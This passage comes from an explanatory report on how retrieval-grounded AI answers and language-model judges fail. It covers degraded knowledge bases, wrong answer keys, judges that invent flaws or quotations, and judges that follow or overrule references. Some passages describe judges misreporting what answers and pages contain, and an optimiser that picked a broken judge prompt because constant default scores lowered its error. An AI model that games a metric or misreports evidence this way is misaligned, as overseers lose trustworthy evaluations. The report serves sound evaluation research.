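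### What happens as a knowledge base degrades

*RAGStress* covers more kinds of damage under controlled conditions. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, started from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. A language model rewrote each question and its correct answer as a short reference article, then produced twelve damaged versions of the article. There were four types of damage at three levels of severity:

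- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
- Contradiction asserts a wrong answer so as to conflict with what the model knows.
- Numeric typos alter figures but keep the label of the correct answer.
- Relevance poisoning replaces content with filler on the same topic.

The resulting knowledge base held 182,546 documents. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. In most conditions, the retriever returned five documents at a time, filtered to a single type. The percentages below are the share of correct answers, averaged over the three severity levels where these apply.

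| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typos | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
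| All documents mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean documents, the five models score almost the same. With factually corrupted documents, all five do worse than with no documents at all, and Llama 3.1 8B falls close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model's accuracy without documents is a poor guide to its accuracy with corrupted ones. Qwen3-32B beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points without documents but trails it by about 45 points under factual corruption. A company that tests two assistants only on clean documents could easily pick the one that fails badly when a document contains factual errors.

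The table casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' conclusion that off-topic material does little harm because models find it easy to discard. If the filler had removed the useful content, accuracy should have fallen towards the level without documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% with the filler and 42.3% without documents, so most of the filler articles must still have revealed the answer. The same problem affects the mixed condition, where about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged but many of those still contained the right answer.

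The severity of factual corruption made little difference to how well the models did. For contradictions, four of the five models did worst at the middle level of severity, but a language model assigned the levels and nobody checked them. The experiment also did not vary how many of the five retrieved documents were bad, although most real collections would deteriorate through a growing share of bad documents. The results are a good guide to which models are fragile, but a poor guide to how often a real assistant would fail.

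### Wrong answer keys

Errors in answer keys can be common even when experts wrote the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. When the set was launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

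In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected edition, released in June, fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Those 147 problems are 42% of the original set, about eight times the share in the first estimate, which was made on an earlier version. Part of the gap may come from problems added later, but the specialists who peer-reviewed the problems had clearly missed many errors.

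Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors". Correcting them raised all the scores but left the ranking of models similar. The faults therefore affected estimates of how good a model was much more than comparisons between models.

*From Small to Large* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing how other models had answered, and flagged 136 as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the flags. Removing those 125 questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. The flags do not establish a 20% error rate, because the audit mostly covered questions on which models disagreed or failed. No person checked the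 result.

Auditors look at such questions because several models giving the same non-key answer can be a sign of a bad key, though how good a sign varies a lot. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same non-key answer to 94 of the questions that all twelve had missed, and the auditors faulted the key in 59 of these (63%). *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied a similar filter to cybersecurity questions, flagging those where at least half the models chose the same non-key answer. An automatic verifier judged the key wrong in 23.8% of about 1,000 flagged questions and right in 65.4%, meaning that in most cases the models had made the same mistake.

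Checking the entries where systems fail finds bad ones efficiently, but it does not show how many remain. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, acknowledges this. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong, and its overall error rate is still unmeasured. Checking a random sample of entries against independent evidence would estimate that rate. Doing the same for a random sample of the reference statements that support an assistant's claims would estimate *a* directly.

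### A satirical page in Google's search results

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers shown above ordinary search results, advised users to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained in a company blog post that month that hardly any serious pages discussed eating rocks. A maker of geological software had republished the article on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that page.

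The answer was grounded in that page. Most people would recognise the joke because they know that rocks are not food, but they would be much less likely to notice that a page gave a false drug dose or tax deadline. Reid wrote that Google had since limited the use of satire and humour in these answers.

### Remedies and their limits

Dating pages is an obvious precaution against outdated material. Ahmed and colleagues tested how much this helps on 50 of their reversals. They gave each model the same old guidance twice, once with an evaluation date when it still applied and once with a later date when it did not. A model that used the dates correctly would switch from the old answer to the current one in all 50 cases. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt included a sentence on when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched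 in all 50 and Llama in 47. The 7B and 8B models improved much less.

A page should therefore show the date it stopped applying, or link to the version that replaced it. But somebody has to add this information, and the company in the example, which forgot to correct its warranty page, would probably have forgotten to do that too.

Dates can also help a retriever choose between pages. Ahmed and colleagues gave equal weight to how well a document matched the question and how recent it was, with a small bonus if the text mentioned that it replaced something. With one current and two outdated documents per question, this scoring lowered the flip rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in medicine and law, but the rate was still between 53% and 61%. Without dates the benefit almost disappeared, and with wrong dates the retriever never chose the current document.

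Warning the model is no more dependable. When asked, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it gave up 35 of 53 correct answers.

Searching the corpus for contradictions can reveal errors without any outside source, but people must check what it finds. In the random Wikipedia sample, 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags were wrong. Its published scores on the WikiCollide test set imply that it caught about 168 of 196 inconsistent facts and wrongly flagged about 119 of 282 consistent ones. It often confused people with the same name, or treated rounding as a conflict. Still, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice, though eight is a small sample. Someone must then work out which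 of the conflicting statements is true. This kind of search also can't find an error that only one page contains or that all the pages share.

Ranking sources by authority helps against jokes, rumours and anonymous posts. It would have done little for the medical and legal questions, because the outdated documents all derived from official sources and would have ranked near the top. Authority also depends on the subject. A geological software company's website may be a respectable source on rocks and should rank highly for most questions about them.

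## How a language-model judge can invent its evaluation

Even if the company corrected every page on its website, its test would still depend on the judge describing those pages accurately. A judge usually returns a verdict, such as "supported", and explains it with claims about what the answer or the page contains, or what the task requires. An *evaluator hallucination* is a groundedness failure in these claims, meaning that the answer, the reference or the task does not support them.

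The definition covers the details a judge gives but not its verdict, because either can be wrong without the other. A judge can correctly reject the claim that return shipping is free but cite a €15 fee that doesn't appear on any page. It can also give a wrong verdict with no explanation, which is an error but contains no invented details.

### Other ways for a judge to be wrong

A person can confirm an evaluator hallucination by comparing one statement with one text. Four other faults look similar but need different evidence.

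*Random noise* is variation between runs on the same material. A judge might pass the claim about repair time in one run and fail it in the next without misdescribing anything. Noise can be small even when a judge is unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automated testing of contract reviews and code ratings. Rerunning an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, yet the same tests had eleven kinds of evaluation failure.

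A *stable bias* is a preference that persists from run to run, such as favouring longer answers, the first answer in a pair or answers from the judge's own model family. A judge that favours length could describe two warranty answers accurately and still pick the longer one.

In a test of factual correctness, a judge applies the *wrong criterion* if it fails the true claim about repair time because no page mentions it. This mistake often comes from the tester's instructions.

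*Reasonable disagreement* arises when the material can be read in more than one way. If a page promised repairs in "five to eight working days", careful people could differ over whether it supports "about a week". In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked 150 summaries against their source documents and agreed 88% of the time (κ = 0.73). The researchers also discarded 181 summaries because nobody could determine whether a suspected error was real.

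A judge's bias can lead to an evaluator hallucination. For example, a judge that favours long answers may justify its choice by citing a detail that the longer answer does not contain.

### What a judge can invent

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models as judges. It describes judges that misreport an answer, fabricate a flaw or alter the task. In a groundedness test, a judge can also invent a supporting passage. The table applies these four errors to the support assistant's answer, which promised a 24-month warranty from the date of purchase, free return shipping and a repair in about a week.

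| What the judge invents | The judge's statement | What the material contains | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | "The assistant promises 36 months." | The answer gives 24 months. | A supported claim fails. |
| A flaw | "The answer starts the warranty on the date of purchase, which contradicts the page." | The page gives the same starting date. | A supported claim fails. |
| A supporting passage | "The page offers free returns." | The page has the customer paying. | An unsupported claim passes. |
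| A different task | "The task is to check whether the page mentions return shipping, and it does." | The task is to check whether the page supports *free* return shipping. | An unsupported claim passes. |

Some of these inventions lower the groundedness score and others raise it, so they can cancel out. If the judge invents a flaw in the starting date and also invents a passage that supports the claim about free returns, the answer still gets the correct score of 2 out of 4, although half the verdicts are wrong.

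Li and colleagues report a case from a 2024 study by Curran, Neehal and colleagues in which a judge changed the matching problems it had to solve in clinical trial design. The judge, LaaJ-alpha, was a prototype built on GPT-4o. *CTBench* (2024) contains a task of this general type. GPT-4o receives one list of participant characteristics from a real trial and another that a model has proposed, and sorts them into matched pairs and unmatched items. If the judge reworded a proposed item until it matched a real one, the tested model would get credit for something it never proposed. A short program could catch this by checking that every item in the judge's output appears in one of the original lists.

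The healthcare review is weak evidence on how common such inventions are. It gives no figure for them, and the second study it cites under the same heading, by Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), found that judges were unreliable at detecting hallucinations in medical summaries, which is a different problem from inventing errors. The review's more encouraging finding, that judges and experts agreed on a median of 83% of items across 13 studies, doesn't settle the question either, because agreement rates compare only verdicts and not the reasons for them.

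Peisakhovsky and colleagues come closer to a measurement. They asked four large models from 2024 to list every statement in a summary that its source document did not support, then compared the lists with errors that people had recorded. When the models reasoned step by step, between 59% and 68% of the items on their lists matched a recorded error. The researchers took 100 of the remaining items from each model and sorted them into five groups:

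- an invented complaint, about information in neither the document nor the summary;
- a complaint that the document lacks something it states outright;
- a failure to draw an obvious inference from the document;
- an objection to a harmless change of wording;
- a complaint that the summary leaves something out, although the prompt asked only about what it contained.

The first two groups are clear evaluator hallucinations, but the most common groups were missed inferences and complaints about omissions. A missed inference is mainly poor reading, and a complaint about an omission can describe both texts accurately but not address what the judge was asked. A judge's false alarm rate therefore overstates how often it invents things.

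### Why judges invent

A judge generates its report the same way the assistant generates its answer, and nothing in that process checks each statement against the page before the judge writes it. Asking the judge to find errors also makes it likely to describe one, whether or not one exists.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave the models only summaries that contained errors, with and without a hint that errors were present. Although the hint was always true, it reduced the share of their complaints that were correct from 77% to 70% for GPT-4o, from 72% to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 65% to 58% for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 75%. With the hint, GPT-4o found four percentage points more of the real errors, and the other three models found at most one point more. A prompt such as "Find the hallucinations in this answer" may well have a similar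 effect, and "Decide whether this answer contains a hallucination" is safer.

The order of the output matters too. Many prompts ask for a verdict followed by an explanation. Since the model generates text from left to right, the explanation cannot influence the verdict. Because the verdict does influence the text after it, a judge that has already written "contradiction" is likely to continue with something that sounds like a contradiction.

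Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied this kind of rationalisation. They wanted to know whether a judge's verdict depends only on the texts. Let *r* be the verdict, *X* the texts and *C* a label that has no bearing on their quality. A judge passes if:

P(*r* | *X*, *C*) = P(*r* | *X*)

Adding or changing the label should not affect the probability of any verdict. The researchers call this cue invariance and apply the same condition to the explanation.

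Five small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, served as judges. In most experiments, they compared two paraphrases of the same summary, both written by one language model, and could prefer either or declare a tie. In some conditions, labels attributed one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. These labels were arbitrary, since the same model had written both.

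With an ordinary prompt and no labels, the judges almost never declared a tie, although the two texts in each pair were supposed to have the same content. Instead, they chose a winner and wrote a few sentences in its favour. Some of those preferences may reflect real differences in wording, but a judge's verdict is not very informative if the judge can always find a reason to prefer one of two equivalent texts.

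The researchers showed the judges one set of labels, then told them the opposite set was correct. Between 76% and 85% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. This fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges first wrote notes with quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could no longer edit.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. With locked notes, the judges declared ties for 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs, and a judge that finds no difference is probably less likely to switch sides. Swapped labels alone barely moved the ordinary judges towards the summary the labels favoured, so part of the switching may be a reaction to being corrected. The study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. Larger judges might also behave differently.

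Telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding is a popular remedy, but it did not help when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With this instruction, between 48% and 70% of the explanations reflected the padding, for instance by treating length as detail, compared with 30% to 55% under the ordinary prompt and 15% to 26% with locked notes. An automatic measure produced these percentages and no person checked them.

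Wahi's experience is consistent with this. Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric for code quality over six rounds, but the rewrites stopped producing gains, and the only reliable improvement came from constraining the order of the judge's output. The evidence is limited because people rated only 15 of the 54 code directories and a model labelled the rest.

A judge can rationalise its mark with a reason that is true. Suppose it marks the support assistant down because a label attributes the answer to an older model, but its explanation cites only the real conflict over return shipping. Everything it reports is accurate, so this is not an evaluator hallucination. But the explanation leaves out why the judge gave the low mark, so someone relying on it would have no reason to check the label.

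### When the judge lacks the evidence

A judge needs access to a page to report accurately on it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of this access by giving the same judge the same prompt with and without the source material.

In one of their examples, a user asked what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs, and the answer does read as careful. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

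Three judges then checked whether source documents supported a set of claims, and their answers were compared with human labels. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge scored far higher with the documents than any judge did without them. As with the two companies that had identical web pages, a more capable judge cannot make up for information missing from its input.

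In the house example, the judge missed an error because it lacked evidence. A lack of evidence can also lead a judge to report errors it has no way to identify. In another experiment, a model wrote responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The judge saw each response but not the instruction, and had to report what was wrong. The researchers stored at most 12 complaints per response, pooled over three runs, and the judge reached that limit for 397 of 1,080 responses. Some complaints may have described real weaknesses in the writing, but any complaint about an unmet requirement was a guess.

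The responses got worse when the model acted on these guesses. They met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after the model revised them to address the judge's complaints. Telling the model to revise without giving it any complaints raised the figure to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%. This judge never saw the instruction, which is an extreme case, but feedback from a more realistic judge, which saw the user's request without the additional constraints, did nearly as much harm.

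Evidence can also be present but hard to find. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of real errors that the judge found by two to five percentage points, a much smaller loss than leaving the source out. The most relevant 11% of the source was enough to preserve 98% of that share. Testers should therefore make sure the right passage reaches the judge before worrying about how much text surrounds it, although more than ten irrelevant documents could cause a larger loss.

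The wrong document causes a different problem. When the judge received a plausible but unrelated text of the same length, its false complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. (Both counts are high because they pool three runs.) In many of those complaints, the judge may have been right that the text it was given did not support the answer. If so, it invented nothing in those cases, and the fault lay with whatever supplied the document.

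Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running their experiments and were able to test 81 of them. Of those, 32 met the numerical standard they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. The measured effects of withholding evidence are large enough to take seriously, but their theory does not predict well how large an effect will be in a new setting.

### Tests that expose an invented evaluation

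The easiest test is to make the judge quote the words it based its verdict on and have a program search for them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) used this rule for a judge that looked for a particular diagnosis in patient summaries. To label the diagnosis confirmed or possible, the judge had to give a short exact quotation that named the condition, and a program checked it. In the warranty test, the same rule would catch the invented passage about free returns and the invented promise of 36 months.

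The search should be for exact words. Wahi describes a looser check on clauses that a system extracted from contracts. It accepted a quotation *A* of a passage *B* if their overlap was at least 0.5, where:

overlap = (words that appear in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (words that appear in either)

The word-overlap check rejected correct quotations that replaced standard wording with an ellipsis. If a passage has 20 different words and the quotation keeps the 8 that matter, the overlap is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4, and the quotation fails. A false quotation can also pass. Suppose the page reads "The customer pays for return shipping" and the judge quotes it as "The company pays for return shipping". The two sentences share five of the seven different words they use between them, so the overlap is 0.71 and the quotation passes with its meaning reversed. Requiring an exact match for each piece of text between ellipses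 would avoid both mistakes.

Even an exact match shows only that the quoted words appear in the text. A judge can quote the starting date correctly from both the answer and the page and still declare that the two conflict. Kumar and colleagues found this weakness in their own scoring. When they gave a judge credit for any complaint whose quotation overlapped with a real error, it appeared to find 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it. The judge without the source had quoted so much of the answer that some quotations were bound to overlap with an error. In a more meaningful comparison, a small language model decided whether each complaint identified the error, and the figures were 65% without the source and 91% with it.

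Quotations also cannot verify claims of absence. A judge that reports "No page mentions repair times" has nothing to quote, and in the clinical study the label "absent" needed no quotation. A program can search for obvious keywords such as "repair", but it may miss a page that uses "servicing". Requiring citations reduces false complaints but does not eliminate them. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, a drop of about 14%.

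*Planted errors* test whether a judge detects known mistakes. For example, the tester changes "24 months" to "36 months" in an answer and checks both the verdict and the reason. If the judge fails the answer but cites the starting date, the verdict is right only by luck. Planted errors alone cannot expose a judge that invents flaws, because a judge that rejected every answer would catch them all.

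Planted errors can also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took details that were true but absent from the source, and which a judge had failed to flag, and replaced them with false ones. The judge then caught 88.1% of the false details. A test that used only these would make the judge look good at spotting unsupported claims, even though it had missed all the original details. Planted errors can also be harder to judge. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts (κ = 0.78) but poorly on deliberately altered ones (κ = 0.24).

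*Clean controls* are answers that contain no errors, so any flaw the judge reports in them is a false alarm. They are the most direct test for invented flaws, if they really are clean. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started with 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as error-free, but 128 turned out on closer inspection to contain errors. A tester who trusted the old labels would have recorded a 26% false alarm rate for a perfect judge, because it would have flagged those 128.

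Some controls depend less on human labels. A tester can give the judge the same answer twice and ask which is better, since the only right verdict is a tie. The tester can also delete the sentence about the starting date from every page and run the test again. If the judge still passes the claim and quotes a page in support, it has made up the quotation.

*Repeated judgments* reveal random variation between runs, so an invention that appears in one run out of five is easy to spot, but they don't expose one that appears every time. The judge in the house example gave the same wrong verdict in all three runs because it lacked the same passages each time. Setting a model to give its most probable output can even make it repeat the same invention in every run.

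Another option is to use a program that cannot write an explanation. Kumar and colleagues linked each claim to its evidence with a small entailment model, which estimates only whether one text follows from another. On answers that stayed close to their sources, it found about as many errors as the language-model judge (93% against 92%) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their sources, it did little better than guessing.

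### Whether a right verdict needs right reasons

If the company only wants to know its assistant's hallucination rate, invented reasons may do no immediate harm, since the formula counts only verdicts. A judge that correctly rejects a claim of free return shipping, but cites an invented €15 fee, still adds the right value to the total. If the company later made returns free and updated the page, a judge that still invented the fee would fail a claim that was now both grounded and true. Checking the judge's reasons can reveal this weakness before the material changes, while the verdicts still look correct.

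The judge's reasons matter much more when somebody acts on them. An employee who reads about the €15 fee might search for a page that does not exist, or repeat the figure to a customer. The risk is greater for a model that revises its own answers, because it may accept every complaint. In the revision experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the outcome depended on whether the complaints were correct, not on how many errors they covered.

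A tester who needs usable reasons should therefore score them separately from the verdicts. Wahi's compliance tests did this for the systems under test. Each case had separate marks for the system's decision, the passage it extracted and its rationale, so a bad explanation was visible even when the decision was correct. However, a language model gave the rationale mark by comparing the rationale with a human reviewer's, and that model could also invent things.

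The risk is greatest when a program uses the scores to improve the judge automatically. In an early prototype of Wahi's, an optimiser repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions and kept the version whose ratings came closest to the reference ratings on a five-point scale. One version replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge responded with prose without ratings, and the surrounding software filled each gap with a 3. The original judge had given scattered 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the human average. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the version with the placeholder.

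## Judges that use their own knowledge, web search or other judges

A judge that describes every page accurately may still have learned something in training that contradicts one of them. Suppose an answer key gives the wrong boiling point for a chemical and the judge model has learned the right one. If the judge follows the key, it marks a correct answer wrong. If it relies on what it learned, it grades this answer correctly, but it may reject a correct key on another question where what it learned is wrong.

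A judge that follows the reference measures groundedness. Testers want this when the reference defines the right answer, as in a summary, or when the judge's own knowledge can't include the facts, as with a company's current return policy. If the judge instead overrules the reference, it measures how well answers agree with its own knowledge. This is a fair substitute for factual correctness if the judge is more reliable than the reference, as it might be when a carelessly written answer key covers basic science.

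Suppose the reference answers are right on 95% of 1,000 questions, the judge's own answers are right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The reference is wrong on 50 questions. If the judge always uses its own answer instead, it corrects 40 of these errors but introduces 190 new ones, because it is wrong on a fifth of the other 950 questions. It then grades 200 questions against a wrong answer instead of 50.

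The judge could be allowed to overrule the reference only when it is confident, but then its confidence has to be reliable. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found that the GPT-6 models they tested were overconfident. It is safer to have the judge base its verdict on the reference and report any doubts about the reference separately. In the example, a person would have to settle the 230 cases where only the judge or only the reference was right, but this would remove 40 of the reference's errors and add none of the judge's.

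### What judges do when the reference is wrong

Judges do not always follow the reference when told to. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving judges false answer keys. They took 1,000 questions from each of three public sets and 452 from a fourth, and replaced each reference answer in two main ways. A *random swap* used an answer of the same type from another question, such as one person's name in place of another's. For a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounded reasonable, such as that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes".

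GPT-4o then wrote two sentence-length answers to each question, one for each reference. Pairing each answer with each reference gave four combinations per question. The researchers checked the material by hand. In one random swap, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell.

| Reference | Answer | Required verdict | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
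| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Yes |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | No |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Yes |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | No |

Thirteen judges graded the answers. The next table shows results for ten of them on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps. The last two columns break down the results for swapped references. All figures are percentages of verdicts that followed the reference.

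| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | False answer, matches the swapped reference | True answer, conflicts with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 18.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
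| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |

(The published breakdown for Qwen-3-30B-think averages 84.5, slightly below its published total.)

GPT-4o passed only 14% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. But those answers were false, so failing them was factually correct. Whenever the reference is swapped, groundedness and factual correctness require opposite verdicts. If the original keys were right, a judge's accuracy on factual correctness is therefore 100% minus its score in the "Swapped reference" column. By this measure, Llama-3.3-70B was right 63.8% of the time, while GPT-5, which followed the swapped reference most often, was right only 4.7% of the time.

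The breakdown also shows that some judges applied neither criterion alone. GPT-4o rejected most of the false answers, but it also rejected 85.5% of the true ones, as though an answer had to match both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted 93% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, as though matching either was enough. The two judges have similar scores for following a swapped reference, but GPT-4o would make an assistant look far worse than Qwen-3-4B-think would.

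Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to a conflict with what the judge learned in training, and two further results support this explanation. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when they swapped in an answer the judge had given. Accuracy also fell only slightly on questions about facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. A judge is therefore more likely to follow a company's page about its own warranty than a page that contradicts a well-known scientific fact.

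Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss with random swaps to 66.2 points but reduced the loss with plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8.

### Whether more capable judges follow the reference

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. On SciQ with random swaps, the Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters lost 42 points, the one with 32 billion lost 49 and the one with 72 billion lost 58.

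The paper's statement that all judges show substantial drops is too strong, because GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Reasoning training also seems to matter. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ, but the version trained to reason before answering lost only 14. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning training reduced the loss on SciQ by only four points, though it helped more on other sets. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways to tell whether size, reasoning or some other change in training explains its smaller losses.

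A study of a later model in the same series is less encouraging. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first identified what each of six models believed about a question, then gave the model a passage and told it to answer from that passage alone. Some passages agreed with the model's belief, while others made an implausible claim, such as that a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with the implausible passages than with those that agreed with its belief, the largest gap among the six models.

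The two studies set different tasks, which may explain the conflicting results. Lee and colleagues' judges compared an answer with a short key, which a model can do without considering whether either is true. GPT-5.2 had to interpret a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy the relevant sentence from a passage, conflicts between the passage and the models' beliefs made little difference.

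GPT-5's high scores may not carry over to checking claims against long documents, which is probably more like interpreting a passage than matching an answer key. A tester can check this by changing a well-known fact in a few reference pages and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change accordingly.

### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

A judge can only correct a reference if it can answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined how well judges perform when they can't. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and the researchers corrected 15 of the 40 because they were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

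Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Each response received three human verdicts, and the researchers excluded the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". Five of the six models then served as judges. Because people had already marked these models' answers, the researchers could compare how well each judge performed on questions it had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong.

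The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. In the paired task, GPT-4o chose between a correct response and an incorrect one. In the single task, it marked one response at a time.

| Task | GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
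| Paired | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a human-written reference, GPT-4o agreed with people much less on questions it could not answer. Another judge, Phi 4, did no better than chance on such questions in the paired task (κ = −0.08). Relying on a judge's own knowledge does the most harm on these questions, because they are often hard for the tested system too, and both may make the same mistake.

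A correct reference nearly closed the gap in the paired task, but the study may overstate this benefit. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also graded the responses, and they could see the reference answers as they did so. If a reference contained a mistake, these annotators and a judge that followed it could agree on a wrong verdict.

People need not write every reference, but they do need to verify the ones they didn't write. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average judge reached a κ of 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's human-verified answers, and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers edited the human-written references to reach a wrong conclusion, κ fell to 0.21 because judges marked correct responses as wrong. Judges sometimes passed a response that conflicted with the altered reference. In a few of these cases the judge had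 noticed the error and overruled the reference, but more often it had made a mistake, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed.

Newer judges can answer more questions, but they still make many errors without a reference. Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, to find factual contradictions in responses without a source. Its balanced accuracy was 81.6%. Another model had inserted errors into some of the test responses, so gpt-6-sol's accuracy on natural errors could differ.

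### Judges that search for evidence

If neither the reference nor the judge's memory is reliable, the judge can look for more evidence. SAFE, the 2024 test that checks each fact in an answer with a web search, is an early example. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider group of judges that can also run programs, query databases and choose each step based on what they have already found.

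The survey writes an ordinary judge's verdict as a function of two inputs:

verdict = *J*(*x*, *C*)

Here *x* is the answer and *C* is all the material the judge receives with it. An agent judge starts with the same inputs, then repeatedly takes an action and adds the result to its record. It bases its verdict on the final record. To check the claim about a 24-month warranty, for example, it might search the company's website, find two conflicting pages, search for an announcement of a change, and fail the claim after finding a dated notice of the cut to 12 months.

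A judge that searches the web still has the basic limitation of a groundedness test, because the search results become its reference corpus. If the company never announced the change and only the outdated page mentions the warranty, the search returns that page and the judge passes the false claim. The web also contains errors, such as the satirical advice to eat rocks.

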